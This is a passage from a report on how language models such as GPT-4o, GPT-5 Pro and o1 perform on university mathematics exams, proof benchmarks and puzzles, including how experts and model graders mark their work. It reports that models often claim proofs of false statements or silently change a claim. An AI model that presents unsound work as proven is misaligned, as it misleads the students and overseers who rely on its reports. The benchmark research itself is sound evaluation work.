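ChatGPT consistently found x = 23 and recognised that Fermat's theorem would help. It then often ignored the 23 and recalculated the exponent, confusing 40 with 41. For example, solving 7x ≡ 1 (mod 41) gives x = 6. This leads to y ≡ 12⁶ ≡ 36, which is wrong because 36⁷ ≡ 21 (mod 41), not 12. Raising y⁷ to the power 6 gives y⁴² = y⁴⁰ × y² ≡ y², so the calculation has found y² instead of y.

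ChatGPT received all parts of a question in one prompt, so its correct answer was already in the text when it made this mistake.

Walker and colleagues also noticed that ChatGPT was unreliable on prove-or-disprove questions, such as whether a certain set of matrices forms a subgroup. It ignored some plain instructions too. When asked to rewrite a formula without certain symbols in a logic question, it often kept using them.

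The researchers regard the mark of 71.1 as a crude lower bound, because they gave ChatGPT no lecture notes and didn't try to improve the prompt. That seems likely, although they didn't test whether notes or a better prompt would raise the mark.

### Four years of coursework at Warwick

The UCL exams cover only the first year. In 2024, researchers at the University of Warwick tested GPT-4o on take-home assignment questions from all four years of mathematics and statistics courses. They gave it only the wording of each question.

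The University of Warwick's *How ChatGPT Performed on University-Level Work* reports that ChatGPT averaged 73.8% on 57 first-year questions, 53.5% on 14 second-year questions and 55.4% on 16 third- and fourth-year questions. The first-year score was close to the upper quartile for Warwick's statistics students, and the other two were close to the lower quartile.

These percentages mean something different from the UCL marks. Markers sorted each answer into green (70–100%), yellow (35–69%) or red (0–34%). *Exploring the use of AI in mathematics and statistics assessments*, by Chongchitnan, Parker and colleagues, then counts each green answer as 85, each yellow as 52 and each red as 17. A flawless set of answers therefore scores 85% and a worthless one 17%.

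Working backwards from the formula, only one set of counts fits each score:

| Year | Green | Yellow | Red | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 | 9 | 5 | 73.8% |
| 2 | 7 | 1 | 6 | 53.5% |
| 3 and 4 | 8 | 2 | 6 | 55.4% |

The counts are more informative than the averages because, after the first year, ChatGPT's answers were nearly always either good or poor. GPT-4o scored 54% by giving a first-class answer to half of the questions and a bad one to most of the rest, rather than by giving mediocre answers throughout.

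The second-year score comes from only 14 questions, so its standard error is about 9 points, and the difference between 53.5% and 55.4% could easily be due to chance. The drop after the first year is large enough that chance is unlikely to explain it.

Chongchitnan and colleagues also report on a larger set of 122 questions, with many more from the later years. GPT-4o still got a first-class score on the first-year questions, but overall it performed like a student in the middle of the 2:2 band (50 to 59), whereas it scored 67% overall on the smaller set. An average over several years of a degree depends heavily on how many questions come from each year.

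The lecturers who had set the questions re-marked a sample of 35 answers. Lecturers complained that proofs were often vague, short on detailed reasoning or seriously wrong, but GPT-4o's scores on proofs and applied questions were broadly similar. Coursework has the advantage of including longer problems than students can finish in an exam hall, but it carries a risk of contamination. The Warwick test also had no student scripts mixed in to keep the marking blind.

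In June 2024, the Warwick researchers also surveyed 145 mathematics and statistics students. 72% agreed that AI usually gives the wrong answer to questions in their subjects, and one called it "hilariously bad at maths". Yet GPT-4o had given first-class answers to 58 of the 87 questions in the smaller set, or 67%. The students' judgement may still have been fair for the version they knew. Among the 86 who had used AI for university work, 74 had used GPT-3.5, the weaker model that came with the original ChatGPT, and only 12 had used a premium subscription.

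### Final exams at Peking University

In *AI for Mathematics*, Ju and Dong (2026) compared older and newer models at Peking University by giving them the same 100 problems from final exams in 11 undergraduate subjects. The models were GPT-4, OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3-mini, and two reasoning models from other companies. Human experts marked every answer from 0 to 5, where 5 meant completely correct and 2 meant a correct main idea followed by an error that ruined the rest.

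GPT-4 scored below 60 out of 100, while several of the reasoning models scored above 90. All five models had the same problems, so easier questions can't explain the difference. Ju and Dong also gave o3-mini 58 problems from the university's doctoral qualifying exams, and it averaged 84.4. It did best in algebra and worst in geometry and topology. Ju and Dong warn that some of the problems may have been in the training data.

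One of the undergraduate problems shows what separated GPT-4 from o1. It concerns Fourier series, which represent a repeating function as an infinite sum of sines and cosines. The function f in the problem is a sum of blocks of cosines. The coefficients in block k are

aₖ × (1/pₖ, …, 1/2, 1, −1, −1/2, …, −1/pₖ)

in order of increasing frequency. No two blocks overlap, the positive numbers aₖ have a finite sum, and aₖ ln pₖ eventually stays above some fixed positive number. Students have to prove that f is continuous and then decide whether its Fourier series converges at x = 0.

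The series does not converge at x = 0. Every cosine equals 1 there, so a complete block adds up to 0. But halfway through block k, the running total is aₖ(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/pₖ), which is larger than aₖ ln pₖ. The total therefore keeps rising above a fixed positive number and falling back to 0.

GPT-4 answered that the series converges because f is continuous. That relies on a false rule, and f is a counterexample to it. The model o1 answered correctly, with essentially the argument above.

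However, the marking of this problem seems generous. In their comments, Ju and Dong accept both models' proofs that f is continuous, but neither proof works as written. GPT-4's proof bounds block k by a constant times aₖpₖ and relies on these bounds having a finite sum. But for the values suggested in the problem, pₖ = 2^(k³) and aₖ = 1/k², the bound is about 15 million times the constant at k = 3, and it keeps growing.

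The proof by o1 gets much closer. It shows that each block equals aₖ × 2 sin(qₖx) times the sum of sin(mx)/m for m from 1 to pₖ, where qₖ is the frequency at the middle of the block. To finish, o1 only needed the fact that this sum stays between −2 and 2 for all pₖ and x. Every block would then be smaller than 4aₖ, and the series would converge uniformly to a continuous function. But o1 never uses this fact. It relies mainly on the blocks having no frequencies in common, which isn't enough.

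This is one problem out of 100, so it can't show how many other marks were too high. The gap between GPT-4 and the reasoning models is probably too large for generous marking to explain. But a score above 90 from expert markers doesn't guarantee that nine out of ten proofs are sound, and stricter tests of proofs give lower pass rates.

### Multiple choice

Multiple-choice tests avoid disagreements between markers. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (Raimondi, Pivi and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,500 new master's-level questions, each with three possible answers. GPT-5 got 90.6% right, with scores ranging from 77.9% in vector calculus to 99.1% in probability.

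With three options per question, random guessing gets a third of the answers right on average. If GPT-5 solved some questions and guessed at random on the rest, its score of 90.6% would mean it solved about 86% of them. Its vector calculus score would mean it solved about 67% of the questions on that topic.

The options can also help a solver who makes a mistake. One question gives the function

f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = sin x₁ sin x₃ + x₂² − cos x₁ sin x₂

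and asks for its gradient, the list of its three partial derivatives, at the point (0, 0, π/2). The answer is (1, −1, 0). A solver who loses the minus sign gets (1, 1, 0), which isn't one of the options, and so has a reason to check the calculation. In ordinary coursework, nothing would warn them. When Raimondi and colleagues looked at the models' wrong answers in vector calculus, they found many errors of this kind, including wrong signs and misuse of the chain rule.

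Because the questions were new, GPT-5 is unlikely to have seen them in training. However, it was one of eight models that Raimondi and colleagues used to check the draft questions. They reviewed the questions that several models got wrong, and corrected or removed any that were faulty. This improves the test, but it may slightly favour these eight models, because a faulty question was more likely to be caught if its answer key differed from their answers.

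GPT-5 was prompted to reply with only the number of its chosen option, so the test measures only final-answer accuracy. Multiple choice is useful for comparing models or subjects because 1,500 questions give a much more precise score than UCL's 33, but it is a poor guide to how ChatGPT would do on an exam that requires proofs.

### How much the version matters

Comparing marks from different years is difficult because the exams usually change along with the models. In 2025, ChatGPT scored 38 on the University of Tokyo's papers, but the 2026 papers were different. *AI is ready, but are the students* (2026) provides a cleaner comparison in physics, with results for GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the same 26 questions about reading graphs of motion. The average score rose from 43% to 84%, and GPT-5 answered 15 of the questions correctly every time.

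Even then, GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4 on one question, answering correctly on 40% of attempts compared with GPT-4's 81.6%, apparently because it misread the graphs offered as possible answers. A student who relied on ChatGPT for one type of problem could therefore find a newer version worse at it, even though that version is much better overall.

Different AI services can also give very different results on the same day. *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math* (Jung, 2026) describes how a Korea Times reporter gave several of them South Korea's new university entrance exam, the College Scholastic Ability Test, in November 2026. The exam tests school mathematics, and the reporter checked the answers against the official key. The free version of ChatGPT got 32 of the 46 mathematics questions right, while Claude Opus 5.5, a paid model from Anthropic, got all 46.

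This was not a controlled experiment, because the services used different settings and tools. They also had to read the questions from PDF files. According to Claude's output, the formulas came through as garbled text, so it converted the pages to images, and it also used Python to check two of its answers. Whether a service was paid for can't be the only factor, because the free version of Perplexity, an AI search service, got 44 right.

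Of the 14 marks ChatGPT lost, 12 were for answers it labelled "unconfirmed" and two were for wrong answers. Of the 34 answers it committed to, 32 (94%) were correct. The score of 32 out of 46 counts an unconfirmed answer the same as a wrong one, but a student who sees "unconfirmed" at least knows to check.

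## Are its proofs correct, or only its final answers?

A bad argument can still reach the right answer, as the flawed solution for the sequence with limit 2 showed. Skipping half of the question is only one way this can happen.

### How a wrong argument reaches a right answer

Two errors can cancel. Suppose the task is to integrate x sin x from 0 to π, and a model writes this:

> Integrate by parts with u = x and v = cos x. The integral equals the change in x cos x between 0 and π, minus the integral of cos x from 0 to π. That last integral is 0. Since cos π = 1, the answer is π × 1 = π.

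The final answer, π, is correct, but v should be −cos x, and cos π is −1. Either mistake alone would have given −π. A student who used the same v to integrate from 0 to π/2 would get −1 instead of 1.

A model can also guess a formula from small cases. The sums of the first one, two, three and four odd numbers are 1, 4, 9 and 16, which suggests n², and that is right. The same method fails when counting the regions inside a circle if straight lines join every pair of n points on it and no three lines cross at the same point inside. One to five points give 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions, which suggests 2ⁿ⁻¹, but six points give 31 rather than 32. The reasoning is equally weak in both cases, and the first guess is right only by luck.

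Finally, an argument for a true result can depend on an unproved claim that is false. One algorithms problem in *QEDBENCH* involves a network of n points, each with d neighbours, where each point is deleted with probability 1 − 1/(2d²). The task is to show that, very probably, every remaining connected piece has at most log n points. OpenAI's model o3-deep-research claimed, falsely and without proof, that at most d(d − 1)ᴸ⁻¹ connected sets of L points contain a given point.

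Take d = 3 and L = 4 in a network without short loops. The formula allows 24 sets, but there are 28:

- 1 set with all three neighbours of the point
- 12 sets with two neighbours and one point beyond them
- 15 sets with one neighbour and two points beyond it

The theorem is still true, because a correct count is also small enough. But the model hadn't proved it, and the expert gave its attempt 0.25 out of 1.

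### Olympiad proofs in 2025 and 2026

In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) measured how often a right answer comes with a valid proof. They collected 5,062 proofs by six models, mostly for school-level competition problems. Thirteen judges, all former contestants at or near International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) level, marked each proof as correct or incorrect.

On 112 problems with a final answer, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 had similar final-answer accuracy. The judges read only the solutions with correct answers, to check whether the proofs were valid. When a valid proof was also required, Gemini's accuracy fell by 8% and o3's by almost 30%. o3 seems to have given both a correct answer and a valid proof on 59.5% of the problems.

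Only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions included a statement that the model couldn't solve the problem, and 109 of those came from o3.

Olympiad results have improved quickly since then. No model did well at first on the March 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), according to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO*. Petrov and colleagues tested models on the exam's six problems and found significant flaws in the proofs. That summer, the models that *MathArena* (2025) tested on the IMO scored below 40%, while OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* reports that one of the company's own reasoning models scored 35 out of 42. GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USAMO, according to the abstract of *Beyond Benchmarks*.

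Like the Tokyo entrance exams, however, these competitions require little university mathematics.

### Expert marks for university proofs

The best evidence on university proofs comes from *QEDBENCH*, which has 272 problems from ten upper-undergraduate and early-graduate subjects. Five models attempted each problem, and 48 experts with doctoral-level training spent more than 1,000 hours marking the results. Two experts marked each problem whenever possible, and a third settled disagreements. The experts could give full credit to any complete proof, even if its method differed from the reference solution.

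| Mark | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Complete, correct and easy to follow |
| 0.9 | One small oversight, such as a missing edge case or a step without full justification |
| 0.75 | One small mistake that doesn't spread |
| 0.5 | Several small mistakes, or a medium-sized one that affects later steps |
| 0.25 | A large early mistake that ruins the rest, or small mistakes throughout |
| 0 | No proof, or a completely wrong one |

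A proof needed a score of 0.9 to pass. The October 2025 version of GPT-5 Pro, one of OpenAI's strongest models at the time, passed on 209 of the 272 problems (76.8%), with an average score of 0.84. Gemini 3.0 Pro did better, passing on 86.4% with an average of 0.91.

Some of those failures had little to do with mathematics. A model scored zero if it returned no valid proof after repeated attempts, for instance because the connection timed out. On the network problem above, GPT-5 Pro's submission contained only the question and an error message. A student using ChatGPT would notice the error and try again. Another GPT-5 Pro proof broke off on the second page and scored 0.25.

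A few questions were also faulty. On one algebra problem, GPT-5 Pro answered that the claim was false and got zero, although the experts wrote in their notes on three other models' answers that the problem statement was at fault. Each zero like this lowers the pass rate by about 0.4 percentage points, so it would take many to explain the gap between 76.8% and 100%.

GPT-5 Pro's average fell to 0.72 in discrete mathematics and 0.74 in graph theory. *QEDBENCH* suggests that models do best where a proof follows a standard recipe. Many differential equations, for example, can be solved by separating the variables and integrating both sides. Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both passed every problem in that subject. Proofs in combinatorics often require a new object, such as a one-to-one matching that shows that two collections have the same size. Claude passed 27.3% of the combinatorics problems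 and Gemini passed 72.7%, its lowest rate in any subject.

This explanation is plausible, but Gemini passed 89.5% of the graph theory problems, which is above its overall rate. There were also only 19 of these problems. Scores on individual problems had a standard deviation of about 0.28, so an average over 19 has a standard error of about 0.06. GPT-5 Pro's shortfall of 0.10 in graph theory could be due to chance.

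### Familiar problems and forbidden theorems

Many of the *QEDBENCH* problems come from well-known textbooks, so the models may have seen the solutions in training. The researchers reworded every problem and then had o3-deep-research search the web for solutions. It found solutions for 88 problems and none for 126. The researchers set aside the other 58 as unclear. The five models together passed 70.4% of the time on problems with online solutions and 69.3% on those without. GPT-5 Pro's average was the same for both groups.

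That is good evidence that easy-to-find solutions didn't have a large effect, but weaker evidence about contamination in general, because a model may have trained on a book or solution manual that a web search doesn't turn up.

Some proofs relied on theorems that the course would not have allowed, and GPT-4o lost marks for the same reason in UCL's Integration exam. In a number theory problem about how the primes are distributed, GPT-5 Pro assumed the Prime Number Theorem (there are roughly x/ln x primes up to x). The expert wrote that this "makes the question pointless" and gave the proof 0.25.

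*QEDBENCH* describes such shortcuts as pervasive but doesn't measure how common they are. The experts marked the proofs for correctness, not for whether they stayed within a syllabus. Only language models re-marked the proofs under a separate rubric with course restrictions, and the scores barely changed. Gemini 3.0 Pro's average, for instance, fell from 0.957 to 0.926.

Two of the researchers' examples are also really cases of missing conditions. In one, several models assumed that a graph was finite when the problem allowed infinite graphs. In the other, all five models used a construction that works only for connected graphs and did not account for that restriction.

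### How much detail does a proof need?

One could object to these pass rates because mathematicians disagree about how much a proof has to spell out. A step that a researcher would skip might be the whole point of a second-year exercise. If the experts demanded too much detail, GPT-5 Pro's proofs may be better than its 76.8% pass rate suggests.

The experts' comments on one algebra problem show that there is something in this. The exercise was apparently to show that two number systems have different structures. One consists of the numbers a + b√3 and the other of the numbers a + b√5, where a and b are rational. The proof goes like this:

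1. Suppose a one-to-one matching φ from the first system to the second preserves sums and products.
2. Then φ leaves every rational number unchanged.
3. Write φ(√3) = a + b√5. Squaring gives 3 = a² + 5b² + 2ab√5.
4. Since √5 is irrational, 2ab = 0. So either b = 0 and a² = 3, or a = 0 and 5b² = 3. Neither equation has a rational solution.

Step 2 needs a reason. Since φ(1) = 1, adding 1 repeatedly gives φ(n) = n for every positive whole number n. Then n × φ(m/n) = φ(m) = m, so φ(m/n) = m/n, and negative numbers follow in the same way.

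GPT-5 Pro left out this reason and did not explain why the coefficients in step 3 can be compared. It scored 0.75, although the scale's wording could have allowed 0.9, a pass, for a step without full justification. The expert gave o3-deep-research 0.5 for a circular argument. It wrote φ(q) = q × φ(1) = q, but taking q outside φ already assumes that φ leaves q unchanged.

Other proofs by GPT-5 Pro failed for even smaller reasons, including two that many lecturers would have passed. One scored 0.75, partly because it used the symbol 0 for the zero element of several different rings. The other lost marks for not citing a source for the fact that the real numbers are uncountable, although the expert wrote, "This is in my view the best solution".

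However, missing details can't account for most of the failures, because GPT-5 Pro's average score of 0.84 is too low. If half of its 209 passing proofs got 0.9 and half got 1, the 63 that failed averaged about 0.47. Even if every passing proof got only 0.9, the failures averaged about 0.64, well below the 0.75 given to a near miss. Some of the low marks were clearly deserved. The key step in one proof was the nonsensical claim that "subtraction distributes over addition".

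Experts also agree more than the objection suggests when they have clear rules. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, judges had guidelines on which omissions were acceptable. Two judges independently marked about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them. Most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error, not because the two had different standards. If the judges' mistakes were independent, each judge was wrong about 5% of the time.

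A practical way to judge a gap in a proof is to try to fill it. The missing reason in step 2 takes only two lines to write, so GPT-5 Pro's proof was essentially correct. No extra detail could fix the count of connected sets, because the claim was false.

### Language models as markers

Expert marking is slow, so many researchers use language models to mark solutions. *QEDBENCH* compared seven of these model graders with its experts, who passed 67.7% of the proofs.

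Meta's Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2% of the proofs, including about three quarters of those the experts had failed. GPT-5.2 Pro was much stricter and passed 74.1%, but it still passed 38% of the proofs the experts had failed. The experts had therefore failed about one in six of the proofs it passed.

DeepSeek-V3's overall pass rate of 72.2% was the closest to the experts', but only because its errors offset each other. It accepted 39.6% of the proofs the experts failed and rejected 12.3% of those they passed. A model grader can therefore give a reasonable score for a whole test while being unreliable on individual proofs.

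Leniency also varied by subject. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's marks were on average 0.36 higher than the experts'. In complex analysis, several models graded more harshly than the experts because they penalized proofs for leaving out routine steps, which the experts allowed.

Some of the marks the models gave are hard to defend. GPT-5.2 Pro gave 0.25 or 0.5 to submissions that contained only the question and an error message. One problem asked for a proof that two statements about spanning trees were equivalent, although one direction was false. A solver showed this with a valid counterexample, but DeepSeek-V3 deducted a quarter of the marks because the solver hadn't proved the claim.

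One of the researchers' main examples is weaker evidence against the model graders than it seems. They criticise the graders for giving 0.9 to proofs of a false statement in algebra, but judging from the graders' comments, the statement was true for every polynomial except the zero polynomial. Several graders took off 0.1 because the proofs missed that case, which is arguably fairer than the 0 the expert gave DeepSeek's solver.

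### Wrong proofs that look right

Experts can also find it hard to spot a bad proof quickly. Feldman and Karbasi (2025), in *Gödel Test*, gave GPT-5 five new conjectures from their own field, which they had expected a strong student to be able to prove within a day. The field is submodular maximisation, the study of how to choose a valuable collection when items overlap in usefulness. A function f that assigns a value to each set is submodular if

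f(A) + f(B) ≥ f(A ∪ B) + f(A ∩ B)

for all sets A and B. In practice, this means that an extra item adds less value to a larger collection. For each problem, the researchers supplied one or two related papers but gave no hints and kept their own conjecture to themselves.

GPT-5 produced nearly correct proofs for three of the five problems. On the first, it had to show how close a known algorithm gets to the maximum of G + H, where G and H are smooth versions of submodular functions and G never decreases. In under three minutes, it proved that the algorithm achieves at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of G's value at the best point plus 1/e (about 37%) of H's, minus a small error. Feldman and Karbasi had conjectured these fractions.

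The flaws in that proof were minor. GPT-5 skipped parts that were the same as in the supplied paper. It also used an inequality about moving from a point y to y + v without checking the required condition that no coordinate of y + v exceeds 1. Each coordinate of v was (1 − y) times a number between 0 and 1, so a one-line check shows that the condition holds.

On the second problem, GPT-5 refuted the researchers' own conjecture by deriving a different guarantee. But it failed on the fourth, which required combining ideas from two papers, and on the fifth, which was harder than the researchers had expected. Both proofs looked convincing until Feldman and Karbasi examined them in detail and found deep flaws. Five problems are too few to give a success rate, but these failures show that a fluent, well-organised proof can at first mislead even the people who set the question.

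More recent tests use harder problems. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid and Srivastava, 2026) tested several AI systems on ten problems that had come up in mathematicians' research, and published referee reports on the solutions. The best model scored 6 out of 10 (Castelvecchi, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, June 2026). Proofs that companies publish themselves are a worse guide to how often a model succeeds. For example, for some of its solutions to an earlier set of First Proof problems, OpenAI presented the best of a few attempts, chosen by people.

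### The newest models

The latest results come from MathArena, a testing project based mainly at ETH Zurich. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) explains that the project has replaced its olympiad tests, partly because models had become too good at them, with three tests based on recent research papers. In one, models give final answers; in another, they are asked to prove false claims; and in the third, they write proofs in Lean, a language in which software can check every step.

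| Model | Final answers, October 2026 | False claims, October 2026 | Lean proofs, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90.4% | 80.2% | 35.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 79.8% | 77.8% | 47.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 83.0% | 39.8% | 39.6% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 45.7% | 58.0% | 17.0% |

One of the false claims is that there is a finite group with an odd number of elements in which two randomly chosen elements commute (give the same product in either order) with probability 1/17. A model gets 3 points for identifying the claim as false, 2 for reporting that it can't prove it, 1 for changing the claim without saying so, and none for claiming to have proved it. A model that always gave the 2-point response would therefore score 66.7%.

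Gemini 4 Argon scored well below that, although it beat Claude Opus 5.5 on final answers. As with o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, a model's final-answer accuracy poorly predicted how reliable its proofs were.

OpenAI's newest models have improved most in admitting failure. On the August set of false claims, none of the 168 responses from GPT-6 Astra, the model behind ChatGPT's "Pro" option, claimed to have a proof. Of these responses, 77 stated that the claim was false, and the other 91 stated that the model couldn't prove it. The model also labelled all 13 of its wrong final answers in that month's other test as guesses. Dekoninck and colleagues describe GPT-6.1 Sol similarly.

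This is a big change from 2025, but the prompt's wording may have helped. The instruction is to *try* to prove something, which makes it easier to report failure than a homework question worded "Prove that". The models also had Python and other mathematical software. The test covers only false claims, so it doesn't measure how often a model's proofs of true statements are valid.

The Lean test measures whether proofs are correct, since the software accepts only valid ones. GPT-6.1 Sol proved 19 of the 53 statements (35.8%). These are research results, much harder than coursework, and writing a proof in Lean is harder than writing it in English. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro proved almost 83% of a set of undergraduate competition problems in ordinary language, while the best specialised Lean model in the comparison proved less than 19% of problems from the same collection. The share of university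 proofs that the same models could write correctly in ordinary language is therefore likely to be far higher than their Lean scores.

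## How does accuracy change as problems get harder?

Models solve fewer research problems than coursework problems, so difficulty affects accuracy. But a problem can be difficult in several ways, and ChatGPT easily solves some problems that most students fail.

### Five kinds of difficulty

The table separates five things people may mean when they call a problem hard.

| Kind of difficulty | A problem that is hard mainly for this reason |
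|---|---|
| Course level | Show that the kernel of a ring homomorphism is an ideal. The proof takes a few lines, but the student needs the vocabulary of abstract algebra. |
| Dependent steps | Find the determinant of a 7 × 7 matrix by hand. The method is routine, but one slip spoils the answer. |
| New idea | Cut two opposite corner squares off a chessboard. Can 31 dominoes cover the rest? |
| Unfamiliarity | Decide which of four sets have a property that the examiner has just invented. |
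| Student failure rate | Evaluate a standard integral at the end of a long exam, when most students have run out of time. |

The domino problem has a short solution. Each domino covers one black and one white square. The two removed corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other remain, and dominoes can't cover them all. A student who has never seen the puzzle may struggle for an hour before thinking of the colours. The solution probably appears many times in a language model's training data, so the model only has to recall it.

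How hard an exam is for students doesn't reliably predict how hard it is for a model. In the UCL exams, GPT-4o scored highest in Multivariable Calculus, the module with the lowest student average. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) reports a similar mismatch in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition. Students did better in 2025 than in 2024, but the models did worse, possibly because their training data included more of the 2024 problems.

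How hard questions are for students better predicted the accuracy of an older model, GPT-3.5. *On the Robustness of ChatGPT in Teaching Korean Mathematics* (Nguyen, Nguyen-The and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 586 questions from South Korea's university entrance exam, where harder questions are worth more points. GPT-3.5 got nearly all the 2-point questions right, about half of the 4-point questions, and 66.7% overall. Diagrams were also an obstacle, though one that had little to do with mathematics. GPT-3.5 got 70.1% of the questions without diagrams right, but only 48.9% of those with diagrams. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview later solved 23 of 54 diagram-free questions that GPT-3.5 had missed.

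### Coursework from arithmetic to abstract algebra

*UGMathBench* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured the final-answer accuracy of 23 models on 5,062 problems from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology's online homework system. Each model answered three versions of every problem, with different numbers in each version.

The best model was o1-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model from September 2024. It averaged 68.0% and got all three versions right on 56.3% of the problems. GPT-4o averaged 60.4% and got all three right on 49.9%.

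For 56.3% of the problems, o1-mini solved all three versions. If it had an independent 68% chance of solving each version, that figure would have been only 31% (0.68³), so its errors were concentrated on certain problems. Changing the numbers in a problem mattered less than the choice of problem, although it still changed the outcome on some of them.

The homework system also rates problems by difficulty, from level 1 to level 6, and accuracy generally fell as the level rose. Accuracy also varied widely by subject. On average, the 23 models got all three versions right on 62.8% of arithmetic problems and over 30% in complex analysis, but on less than 10% in differential equations and financial mathematics.

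Course level can't explain this order, because complex analysis is rarely an easier course than financial mathematics. The choice of problems may explain part of it. The share of problems rated level 4 or higher is 46% in differential equations and 47% in financial mathematics, but only 8% in complex analysis.

On a sample of 100 problems, students were right 56.5% of the time on their first attempt and 96.1% by their last. So o1-mini seems to have been at least as accurate as a typical student on the first attempt. It might have done better without the test's limit of 2,048 tokens per answer. Xu and colleagues noticed that it sometimes made mistakes because it shortened its working.

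### Long chains of steps

As with the 30-step solution in the first section, if a solution has n independent steps and each has a chance p of being right, the chance that they are all right is pⁿ. Fifty steps at 99% each give 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. Twenty steps at 95% each give 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

The formula also gives the length at which the chance of success falls to one half. Setting pⁿ = 1/2 and taking logarithms gives

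n = ln 2 / (−ln p)

If each step is correct with probability p, independently of the others, a solution has about a 50% chance of being entirely correct at 69 steps for p = 99% and at 693 steps for p = 99.9%. Raising accuracy per step by less than one percentage point can therefore make solutions ten times as long feasible. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this argument to explain why small gains on short tests can matter a lot on long tasks.

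But the formula holds only if models never correct themselves. If a model gets 95% of its steps right at first and then fixes four out of five of its mistakes, only 1% of its steps stay wrong. Its chance of getting a 20-step solution right then rises from 36% (0.95²⁰) to 82% (0.99²⁰).

The formula also fails when errors are correlated. For example, a model might choose the right method for a 20-step problem 95% of the time and then make no mistakes, but get every step wrong the rest of the time. On average, 95% of its steps would be right, and so would 95% of its complete solutions.

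Earlier errors can also make later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number, then named one word at a time and asked for the running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Most models were nearly perfect on the first addition. But without written working, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 additions without a mistake. At a constant accuracy of 99% per step, it would have had about a 50% chance of getting through 69.

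The researchers then inserted wrong totals into the conversation history. The more errors they inserted, the worse the models did at the 100th addition. Reasoning models didn't have this problem. In a single reply, GPT-5 could handle over 2,100 additions, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that a formula like pⁿ fits badly even on repetitive tasks such as adding long numbers or reversing a list. In their alternative, small inaccuracies inside the model build up as the task gets longer, and the model writes a wrong token once they pass a threshold. Their formula depends on the task length c, a noise rate r, and a number q that roughly counts the plausible ways to go wrong. For q = 2, it simplifies to

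accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

The table compares this with pⁿ when both formulas give 50% at the same length.

| Length of task | Accuracy under pⁿ | Accuracy under the threshold formula, q = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of that length | 84% | over 99.9% |
| Half | 71% | 94% |
| The same | 50% | 50% |
| Twice | 25% | 16% |
| Four times | 6% | 4% |

Under the threshold formula, accuracy stays near 100% on short tasks and then drops steeply on longer ones. The underlying noise rate stays the same, even though the drop can look like a sudden loss of ability. Raju and Netrapalli tested their formula on eight tasks with 200,000 prompts. It usually fitted well but failed completely in one case. University problems mix very different kinds of steps, so there's no reason to expect them to follow the same curve.

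### The "Illusion of Thinking" dispute

In June 2025, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple started a public argument about a steep drop of this kind. They tested reasoning models, including o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on four puzzles that can be made any size.

One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a disc on a smaller one. To move n discs, the solver moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, then moves the largest disc to the target peg, and then moves the n − 1 discs on top of it. This takes M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1 moves. Since M(1) = 1, M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1.

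Every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero once the puzzles passed a certain size. As the puzzles approached that size, the models began to write out less of their working, although they were well below their output limit. Including the algorithm in the prompt didn't help. The Apple researchers concluded that reasoning models had fundamental limitations.

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the test. In the River Crossing puzzle, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. With a three-person boat, the puzzle is impossible for six or more pairs, but the test counted these cases as failures. This objection is correct, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed the three-pair version, which can be solved in 11 moves.

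Lawsen also argued that the answers were too long. At about 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 discs but not 13. However, most models failed before nine discs, which need only about 5,000 tokens. Lawsen attributes this to models stopping before they reached the limit, and one did write that it was stopping "to avoid making this too long". But *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports a later Tower of Hanoi test in which models still failed even though the token limit did not cut off any answers.

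When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 discs, several models wrote one with very high accuracy. There were few trials, and programs for this puzzle are common in textbooks. The results show that the models knew the method, but not that they could work through the moves without a program.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, to reduce the effect of solution length. The model still ran into trouble at around eight discs. On solvable River Crossing puzzles, it reliably handled 100 pairs with a boat for four, but four or five pairs with a boat for three were much harder.

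The larger puzzle is easier because one pair can ferry the others across, one pair at a time. This moves all 100 pairs in 197 crossings without separating anyone from their agent. With only three seats, pairs have to split up, and far fewer sequences of crossings are safe.

Output limits and impossible puzzles therefore explain only part of the failures. But the number of moves is a poor measure of how much reasoning a puzzle needs, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on the 31-move Tower of Hanoi yet failed the 11-move river crossing.

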